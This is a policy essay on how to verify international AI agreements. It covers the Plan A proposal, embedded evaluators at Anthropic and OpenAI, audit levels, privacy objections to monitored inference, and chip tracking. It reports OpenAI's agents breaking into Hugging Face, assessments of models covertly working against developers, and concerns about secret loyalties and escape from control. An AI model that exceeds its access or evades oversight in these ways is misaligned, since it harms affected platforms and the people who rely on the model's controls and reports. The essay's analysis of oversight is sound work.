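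Larsen accepts in a supplement to the plan that building so many data centres makes sense only if covert projects are a serious concern and both verification and the threat of destruction are reliable. If the threat failed, the countries would resume their race with far more computing power than they had before the deal.

### Whether the rivals would agree

The group expects China to want a deal because it is behind. In the scenario, the United States has more chips and better models, and its lead would grow as AI took over more of the research. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that whatever attracts China would put off the United States. Plan A gives Chinese companies access to American algorithms and time to catch up, but China would see a deal that preserved the American lead as an attempt to contain it. Good monitoring equipment would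 not settle this, because the disagreement is about who ends up stronger. China also may not consider itself behind. Kokotajlo answers that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal.

*Proving the Negative* considers a smaller agreement, in which the two countries declare their largest training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without limiting capability. This would reduce the risk of a nasty surprise, but it would appeal to both countries only if neither expected a short lead to become lasting dominance. A country that did would prefer to keep its work secret.

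The actual talks have been more modest still. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported in November that American and Chinese officials had met in September to discuss an emergency channel for serious AI incidents, but that it was not yet working. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) think the talks should stay modest and avoid anything resembling arms control. Plan A estimates a 5% to 20% chance that its plan or something like it will happen, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

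### What the other countries would get

Plan A removes the central agency but leaves the power to inspect with two governments, and every other country has to rely on their reports. Alexander describes the other countries as observers who do not really vote. They follow the rules and in return receive data centres, access to the AI models and a share of the wealth. He adds that their participation is not strictly necessary, because none of them could do much with AI alone.

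The scenario has no fixed procedure for deciding what to prohibit. Countries ban a training practice when most of them, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. In the scenario's example, the American president and Xi Jinping settle the matter by telephone. The two powers choose Canada and Mongolia because a rival army could easily reach the data centres there. This would put both countries in an especially awkward position, although they receive money and jobs for taking the risk.

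Two governments with this much control might also agree to drop the parts of the deal that protect everyone else, such as the limits on reading what people ask their AI systems. One reader of the critique argued that any such plan has a close variant that gives more power to the people carrying it out, and that they would always prefer that variant.

The authors' main answer is what they call total research transparency. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, this means that everyone could see almost anything a researcher at an AI company can see, such as training code or a model's design. Anyone could also run the same experiments as the company's researchers. Customer data and model weights would stay secret. The weights are excluded partly because a covert project could use stolen or published weights to catch up.

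Outsiders would then have evidence of their own. If a company broke a rule, researchers at competing companies would have the expertise to notice and a reason to complain. A developer would also find it much harder to train a secret loyalty into a model that other governments or armies relied on. Since every company could learn from the leaders' methods, dozens around the world could reach the frontier. Kokotajlo argues that if there were more frontier companies in more countries, and the public could see how they trained their models, it would be harder for any company or government to abuse its power over AI. He thinks most alternatives would concentrate power more.

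Publishing the research seems better for other countries than sharing it only between the two rivals. In the discussion of the plan, one reader proposed that China and the United States station officials in each other's laboratories and keep new discoveries secret from everyone else. Another pointed out that if a laboratory then found a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know the method and could each use it in secret.

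But transparency does not give anyone else the right to inspect. A German or Kenyan researcher could read the published code but could not enter a data centre to confirm that the chips there were running it, or search for hidden chips. The new frontier companies would also depend on chips whose sale Washington and Beijing controlled, so they would spread power only as long as those two governments allowed it.

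Planned Obsolescence supports total transparency but notes that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable trade secrets, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. It predicts that governments will more likely have to settle for a narrower system, in which outside auditors see what the public cannot.

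## The case for national regulators and several independent auditors

Outside auditors can already work inside AI companies without a treaty. By late 2026, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had office space at Anthropic, and OpenAI had agreed to admit four outside groups. Supporters of a dispersed system want to build on these arrangements. Each government would regulate the developers in its territory, and several independent auditors would do most of the detailed checking.

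### Why several checkers might do better than one

Such a system could begin at once, whereas an international agency could take years to negotiate. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, which needed only the consent of those four companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. The four compete fiercely and would have been very unlikely to show this to each other.

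National authorities also have the force of law. A court can order a company to hand over its records, whereas an international inspector needs a state's consent to enter a building. When one authority is reluctant, another may act. The Trump administration had encouraged AI companies to police themselves, but in November 2026 California sued OpenAI, whose agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face that July. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counted the break-in among 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

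Several auditors can also make up for one another's mistakes. If each of three auditors had a 60% chance of noticing a violation, and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would miss it only about 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). A company that wanted a clean report would also have to win over three organisations instead of one.

In practice the auditors' mistakes would be related. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes an estimate that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, and many of their staff have worked with the same people and use similar methods. If a company withheld the same file from all three auditors, they would all miss whatever was in it, even if none of them were corrupt. How much the audits catch therefore depends heavily on what the auditors can see.

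### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a rigorous check of a developer's practices and its safety and security claims by a third party with deep access to non-public information. Some of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would do such audits, so they have a professional interest in the idea. The paper sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much an auditor has to take on trust.

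| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor can conclude | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A particular AI system, for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | The system has certain properties, provided the company's information is accurate | Frontier AI generally, as a starting point |
| AAL-2 | The company as well as its systems, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | The most advanced developers, as a near-term goal |
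| AAL-3 | The full range of the company's systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | The same, with more confidence | Nobody yet, because it is not feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same range, continuously, with checks that can withstand deception | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Nobody yet, because it is not feasible |

Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. Higher levels need more access, which might include model internals, the training process, compute allocation, records of safety decisions and interviews with staff. A company could protect its most sensitive material by showing it to only a few auditors, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

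They want auditors to look at the whole company because a model can do harm without going on sale, for example if thieves steal its weights from a badly protected laboratory. They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse when those conditions change, because an accurate finding can become misleading within days if the company alters the model or the software around it.

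An auditor at AAL-2 still has to take some of the company's claims on trust. That may be enough to expose a careless or overoptimistic company. In verification between states, it would not satisfy a foreign government that suspects the company of lying. Satisfying that government would require AAL-4, which nobody yet knows how to provide.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it cannot publish all of its safety evidence, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. It therefore shows more to embedded assessors, who are outsiders working inside the company with access similar to that of its staff. They publish their evidence and conclusions about the risks.

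The six METR employees have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model will act against its developer's intentions. The evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other developers, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it leaves fewer people who could spot the team's mistakes.

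Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories it defined beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thought them justified. Anthropic had apparently wanted more control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic says this does not describe all of its discussions.

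Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR alone in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier have less access but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

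METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic pays another embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

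A separate METR project, which ended in November, gives some idea of what an auditor can achieve with good access. METR examined Anthropic's internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed its employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. It also found that the public version of the risk report understated how much the work was speeding up. METR published these findings while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which is good evidence that an auditor without legal powers can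 still embarrass a company.

But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A second auditor with only the published version could neither confirm nor correct METR's estimate, so several auditors would have helped little unless Anthropic had shown the redacted evidence to at least one more of them.

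### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* gives each of four organisations a different task:

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether the safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
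| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment is under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a broader assessment planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, in order to find and fix faults | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

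OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affected its conclusions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further condition, under which Apollo can publish what employees tell the assessors only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

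*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the cost of compute and supplies the equipment. OpenAI approves the staff whom Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, but Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders cannot examine for themselves.

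In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may well deter employees from reporting anything awkward.

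OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The pilots could still reveal serious problems. But thezvi, who welcomes the pilots, points out that none of the four examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Their tasks also overlap very little, so the others would probably miss one assessor's mistake.

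### What laws and pledges require

Both companies let the assessors in voluntarily. NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no law required developers to use outside evaluators, and that the European Union's AI Act only recommends it.

The Act does give the European Commission some power to investigate for itself. The Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the model and its source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. However, these powers concern models on the European market, so a model that an American company used only in its own laboratory might fall outside them.

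American states rely more on disclosure than on inspection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. The framework must describe how the developer uses outside evaluators, but the law does not require the developer to use any. A violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

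The main federal document is the White House accord on AI, which executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed in the autumn of 2026. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the results. The accord does not specify what the auditor may see or publish. When a reporter asked whether it was binding, President Trump answered, "I think it's morally binding, yeah." thezvi doubts that a board committee is much of a safeguard by itself, since OpenAI already had one when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

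Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation that would go much further in the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require frontier developers to assess risks, undergo outside testing and admit evaluators into their laboratories. Under it, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

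This was more ambitious than a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. The draft would have let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous and poorly protected model, using an independent evaluator's assessment as support. It would also have overridden some state laws. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi recounts that Anthropic's head of federal affairs defended the override as a trade for a stronger national standard, but thezvi thought the standard was too weak to justify it. A dispersed system loses some of its value if federal law stops states from acting when the federal government does not.

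The US government can also act without a statute, though not always competently. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written in June 2026 by the former White House adviser Dean Ball, argues that a nominally voluntary federal testing programme had become a licensing system. The government had withdrawn public access to Anthropic's model Fable and had OpenAI restrict the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies. Yet nobody knew what a developer had to do to get approval. Officials had fired the new head of the federal testing centre within days, and much of its staff had reportedly been told to stop work. Independent auditors could have supplied some of the missing expertise, but they would still have needed a standard to audit against.

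### Who chooses and pays the auditor

SE Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. Anthropic announced its terms a month later. They addressed one obvious worry by ruling out a veto, but did not give METR any legal right to stay. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. It admits that the comparison is imperfect, and the main difference is that a bank cannot remove its examiners.

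METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Such ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British firm that assesses safety-critical systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers.

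Evaluators' weak bargaining power may do more damage than friendship with developers. Those who complain too much risk not being invited back. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its release and received four, although 20 are often necessary according to the evaluators' own voluntary standard. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

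A legal right of access would help most with this. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told NPR that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Developers could then no longer threaten to end the arrangement, and auditors could insist on the time they need. The law would also have to cover models that developers never release.

Access alone would not stop developers from hiring lenient auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on payment methods that would make auditors less dependent on developers. One option is a common fund that all developers would pay into and an independent body would spend. If that body also chose the auditor, a developer could not reward a favourable report with more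 audit work. These safeguards should cover more than audit fees. Accenture, for example, also has a partnership with Anthropic to promote the company's AI tools to businesses.

Somebody would still have to decide who is fit to be an auditor. Fathom, a nonprofit, has promoted legislation for "independent verification organisations" that would check AI companies' work. Official accreditation could keep out auditors who are incompetent or beholden to the companies they check, but whoever granted it would gain some of the central power that a dispersed system is meant to avoid.

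It would also need a standard of good auditing, and Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science cannot yet provide one. Developers rarely make precise claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra would rather have developers publish more of the underlying evidence, because a field that relies on private judgements will struggle to develop standards. This is a strong objection to treating a present-day audit as a certificate of safety, but a weaker one to audits of simpler matters, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised or reported its incidents.

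### Developers beyond the border

None of these reforms would give a regulator power over a foreign developer that does no business in its country. The European Commission can threaten a company with fines and the loss of European customers, but a secret government project has no customers to lose. A developer might also move its training to a country with laxer rules if it could still obtain the chips.

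Allies could reduce the problem by accrediting the same auditors and accepting each other's reports. They could also let foreign experts join a domestic audit, which would give a country without frontier developers some first-hand knowledge of the models it uses.

National regulators and independent auditors are unlikely to be enough for the United States and China to verify each other's AI development. American auditors have no right to enter Alibaba's data centres. The Chinese government would have little reason to rely on METR's reports on Anthropic, even if METR was fully independent of the company, because the American government could have hidden a project from METR.

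## The case against building a powerful verifier

National regulators and auditors are probably too weak to satisfy a suspicious rival, but some people would rather accept that weakness than build something stronger, mainly because they fear surveillance. If most businesses, laboratories and political campaigns come to do their work with AI, anyone who can read what the data centres process can see most of what goes on in society.

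A verifier that watched only training would learn fairly little about the public. But a developer could disguise a forbidden training run as inference for customers, and AI agents doing AI research also use inference. A thorough verifier therefore has to inspect inference too, including what users type.

Supporters of controls on chips have acknowledged part of this danger. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) warned that badly designed controls could harm people's privacy.

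### Monitored inference

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a July 2026 critique of Plan A, states the objection most fully. Plan A would move nearly all AI computing into data centres that governments can monitor. The critic expects optical taps, which copy the signals in a fibre-optic cable, to give governments unencrypted traffic that would be technically trivial to read. The critic compares this to giving the government physical access to every file on your computer, and doubts that any oversight so universal has ever been justified.

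One reader replied that the American government could in theory already read people's conversations with any model that runs on large commercial servers. Another answered that officials currently have to make a company hand over its records, and need a good reason to suspect wrongdoing. They could lie about the reason, but they would still have to give one to somebody. This difference is important because a company can challenge a demand in court, whereas nobody outside the government might ever learn that officials had read the traffic from a tap.

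Plan A does offer some privacy, in the form of "zero data retention", which means that the provider does not store what users ask or what the model answers. The critic's complaint is that very little computing would qualify. The critique gives these worldwide caps:

| Protection for users | Cap in H100-equivalents | Share of the three caps combined |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention, for consumers | 100,000 | 0.0001% |
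| "Probabilistic" zero data retention | 100 million | 0.1% |
| None | 100 billion | 99.9% |

AI Futures Project did not dispute these figures in its reply. They are upper limits, and the world would take years to reach the largest one. But the protection looks limited even earlier in the scenario. In 2032 the American computing allowance alone is 5 billion H100-equivalents, and the two protected categories together could cover only about 2% of it. The cap on full protection is a fifteenth of the capacity of the largest data centre known in 2026.

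A small model can answer many questions on a few chips, so a larger share of conversations than of computing would stay private. However, the critic notes that only comparatively weak models would be eligible. People would presumably want stronger ones for their most important work, which is often also the most sensitive.

### Who would enforce privacy

Under Plan A, either country could destroy the other's chips if it abandoned the deal, but there is no similar penalty for a government that reads its own citizens' messages. China would have little reason to punish Washington for spying on Americans. The critic calls the privacy provisions "a hope, which is not a plan", and expects governments to drop them because the rest of the deal would work just as well without them.

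AI Futures Project replied that Plan A would still work with a much larger share of private inference. This is a significant concession because it means the low caps are not essential to the plan. But AI Futures Project did not explain in its reply who would make a government respect the higher caps.

Engineers have some partial remedies. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes data centres whose chips keep users' queries encrypted in memory, so that the provider cannot read them and a court cannot order it to hand them over. A verifier would need another way to confirm that the hidden computation was ordinary work for customers. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that the parties can write inspection software that retains only what its task requires, and can all examine its code, whereas they cannot examine a human inspector's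 memory. But someone the public trusts would still have to confirm that the data centre was running the agreed code.

A verifier could also examine only records of chip use, without reading conversations. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company keep a database of its workloads, listing the hours of chip time, the model and the type of work. The public would see only totals, such as the share of computing used to make models more capable. Both helped write Plan A, so this is some evidence that its supporters are looking for less intrusive methods. But their sample records still include a user's account identifier. They think the basic version would not work against companies with a strong incentive to cheat, and that further auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%.

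### The ban on open-weight models

People can avoid a monitored data centre by running a model on their own equipment. This requires an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Plan A would let people keep existing open-weight models but stop companies from training new advanced ones after 2030.

The critic considers this a serious loss even though few people run open-weight models themselves, because a medium-sized company can put one on its own servers and customers can choose a provider that competes on privacy. The critic also compares open-weight models to strong encryption. If enough ordinary people use encryption, the government cannot treat its use as a sign of guilt, and everyone else can switch to it if they need it.

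In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander accepts that banning open-weight models is a real drawback, but doubts that many would survive without the ban. Recent ones cost more than $100 million to train, and a company that had spent $10 billion on one might not want to give it away. Governments may ban them anyway, because developers cannot add safeguards to a model that people run for themselves. The critic also thought the chance of keeping such models throughout a period of very fast AI progress was "pretty low", but saw no reason to give up the argument.

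Plan A intends published research to replace published weights. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader. One reader of the critique thought these companies would compete on privacy, because the agreement would keep them from competing on capability. European governments that used AI for state secrets might also insist on checking one another's providers. The critic doubted that these governments would extend the same protection to foreign citizens.

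Safety is also a reason for the ban. An AI Futures Project member conceded that without it, terrorists would probably engineer pandemics eventually, though better defences might prevent the worst.

### Chips and controlled medicines

Alexander's main reply to the surveillance objection is that governments already regulate other goods in much the same way. In the United States, factories that make addictive medicines such as Xanax and pharmacies that buy them must register and accept inspections. Pharmacists enter each sale in a database that doctors across the state can consult. The rules cause a lot of paperwork and occasional shortages, but few people would call the result a dictatorship, and a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14.

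By his estimate, Plan A would raise the chip industry's regulatory burden from about average for American industries to heavier than that of 95% of them. Ordinary phones and laptops would need no licence, because training one frontier model on them would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could do secretly. If production approached twice its current level, governments might tax these devices or have manufacturers redesign the chips.

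He adds that monitoring is already widespread. In January 2026 the Trump administration required chipmakers to identify their customers and obtain proof that those customers identified their own customers. OpenAI had banned a user over posts about gun violence months before the user killed eight people in Canada. About a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the authorities, and the company decided not to.

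The comparison with medicines is persuasive about chip sales and factory inspections, but it does not resolve the complaint about inference. A medicine rule as intrusive as the plaintext taps would let officials listen to what patients tell their doctors. OpenAI's conduct shows that users have less privacy than they may assume, but that is a poor reason to give governments direct access too. Alexander and the critic could both be right, because a government could keep a strict register of chips without tapping anyone's conversations.

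### Whether the alternatives concentrate power more

AI Futures Project answers that opponents have to compare Plan A with what would happen otherwise. *AI 2040* argues that even if companies learn to control superintelligence, a tiny group or one person might win the race and have the world's only superintelligent systems for some months. Some of the things they could do with those systems would amount to taking over the world. AI Futures Project also expects surveillance to be worse than under Plan A in its other scenarios, except for Plan S, a halt lasting decades.

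Governments can acquire power over AI without a treaty or a verifier. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* quotes a memo in which Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the US government would be "approving access customer by customer" to GPT-5.6. An opponent of verifiers could fairly reply that a government that does this should not get better tools.

The strength of the comparison depends on how likely a decisive winner is. People who expect superintelligence within a few years may accept a good deal of monitoring to prevent one company from controlling it, but those who think it is distant, or that several companies will keep pace with each other, would give up privacy for very little.

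The comparison also assumes that governments would carry out the plan well. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* likens Plan A to a fairy tale in which leaders suddenly set aside personal interest and greed. One reader of Plan A imagined how an honest but overstretched regulator might handle it. In this scenario, the American agency has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they worry that a data centre in the ocean is harming fish. An Indian company publishes too little about a new training technique, and foreign competitors copy it before the agency has finished asking questions. The reader thought such a system might slow progress by half at most, and would favour the companies and countries most willing to get around the rules.

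### The neighbouring-plan argument

The critic's point about removable privacy rules is one case of a more general argument, that any plan for managing AI has a similar version that gives more power to the people carrying it out, so they would choose that version instead. Plan A with private inference, for example, has a version without it. Voters could in theory insist on the better version, but the reader who made the argument was very pessimistic that they would, and concluded that nothing short of Plan S could avoid concentrating power.

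This argument is too broad as a general rule, because it would apply equally to tax offices, whose officials could keep some of the money, and to armies, whose generals could take over the government. Both things happen, yet many countries have had fairly honest tax offices and obedient armies for generations. People who try to take more power usually need the cooperation of others who would lose by it, and courts, rivals or voters can punish them for trying.

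The objection also applies to Plan S. Governments would still need inspectors and the power to shut data centres down, and they could enforce the halt on everyone except their own secret projects, though they would have fewer private conversations to read. The reader who imagined the overstretched regulator proposed also destroying chip factories and many existing chips, because governments are better at controlling machines than ideas. AI Futures Project thought this might be as good as Plan A, but pointed out that a covert project with 100,000 chips would have a greater advantage if nobody else had many.

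The argument is much stronger against protections that a government can remove without facing retaliation. Fear of retaliation protected the inspectors at Votkinsk and in Utah, but a government that stopped protecting its own citizens' privacy would have no such fear. Alexander similarly worries that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban on open-weight models without also requiring companies to publish their research. AI Futures Project replies that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that a group of governments including some real democracies would be far less bad than one global dictator.

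### Resilience instead of control

Other opponents doubt that the world needs this much control. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but over decades, because people and organisations need time to change how they work. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology, and they would rather make society more resilient.

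Resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm that AI causes, does not require anyone to inspect a data centre. A hospital that can keep treating patients through a cyberattack is safer whether the attacker used a licensed model, a stolen one or one from a covert project.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain why it is hard to combine this strategy with central control, in a passage that a reader quoted in a discussion on Astral Codex Ten. Keeping powerful models in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also increase the market power of a few companies. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people using AI for exploitation, terrorism or attacks on democracy. They would often respond to those dangers by making powerful AI more widely available, which could be disastrous if superintelligence were near. The exception is transparency, which they think helps in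 either case.

Resilience would not give governments most of the information a verifier could. A government with well-defended hospitals would still not know whether a rival was secretly training a forbidden model, or whether a developer had put a secret loyalty into the systems the government's army relied on. Transparency rules would help only if developers told the truth. Governments could accept this uncertainty if no model was likely to give its owner a decisive advantage, but if one might, each government would still have a reason to race to build it first.

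In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend work on both resilience and verification technology, provided that each measure is cheap or useful even if automated AI research turns out not to be dangerous. They also want to avoid any new regulatory apparatus likely to be misused, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. On these terms, governments could develop monitoring equipment without yet giving anyone the authority to install it.

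One sceptic about superintelligence, writing in the Astral Codex Ten discussion, promised to support some form of international agreement if AI raised annual economic growth above 10%, if job losses from AI pushed unemployment above 20%, or if AI posed a proven security threat much worse than anything seen by July 2026. But Alexander thinks the monitoring equipment would take a year or two to get ready, so governments that waited for such evidence before starting work might have nothing to install when they needed it.

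## Can hidden chips and data centres be found?

Inspectors can only visit a data centre they know about. If a government kept 100,000 chips at a site it never declared, an international agency, a rival state and an independent auditor could all miss them, however good their access elsewhere. The main proposal is to track every AI chip from the factory onwards and work out how many are missing. Satellites, electricity records and spies would then help to find them.

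### Following a chip from the factory

Accounting for chips begins at the factory, where inspectors can count the silicon wafers that go in and the working chips that come out. Each chip gets a serial number and a registry entry. Sales records show who bought it, and each owner has to report when it moves, changes hands or breaks. Someone then checks that the chip is where the registry lists it. The number missing on any date is the number made minus those found and those destroyed under supervision.

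Chips sold before the agreement have no such history, so the verifier has to reconstruct it. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty to halt large training runs, would collect several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server builders such as Dell and Supermicro. National authorities would see the complete records, while international inspectors would check samples. Scher and colleagues expect that even a secret government project will have bought its chips through a traceable channel. They also suggest that governments buy and destroy broken chips so that nobody can repair them for use at an unmonitored site.

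*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to confirm where a chip is. Inspectors can visit the data centre, count the chips and install cameras, and they could start almost immediately. Alternatively, the chip can answer signals from servers in known places. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This method spares the owner a visit and reveals only the chip's rough location. But the chip proves its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could have a device elsewhere answer in its place. Current chips are probably not secure enough to stop a well-funded government from extracting the key, so a verifier would have to start with visits.

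Such accounts can reveal that chips are missing without showing where they went. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the missing 50,000 reached China.

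In a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips over searching for buildings. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so a search for very large buildings could miss a very large run. The chip supply chain is also concentrated, so the verifier can start counting at a small number of places. MIRI's *Summary* of the report adds that many data centres do not train AI, so a search for buildings would waste effort on harmless ones.

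This is a good reason to begin with chips, but the accounts are only as reliable as the production figures. A state with its own chip factories could leave some of the chips it makes off the records, so inspectors would need access to the factories as well as the data centres. In practice, Scher and Thiergart would monitor both chips and buildings.

### How the limit on training changes the search

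How thorough the accounts have to be depends on the size of the training run that the rules forbid. In practice, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training, or 40% of its peak. Over 100 days it completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Dividing the size of a run by that number gives the chips it needs:

| Training run | H100s needed for 100 days | Cost of the chips | Power, including cooling |
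|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | $900 million | 40 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | $9 million | 400 kilowatts |
| 10²² FLOP | 3 | $90,000 | 4 kilowatts |

The costs assume about $31,000 per chip, the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. The power figures double each chip's 700 watts because, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips.

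If the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, the verifier can ignore nearly everyone who could not spend hundreds of millions of dollars on chips. At 10²⁴, the upper limit in the draft treaty, it also has to watch start-ups and research organisations with a few million dollars. At 10²², three chips in an office would be enough to reach the limit, and no verifier could find every office that had them.

The 100 days are only an example. A violator could take 400 days and use a quarter as many chips, so the verifier has to look for clusters much smaller than those in the table.

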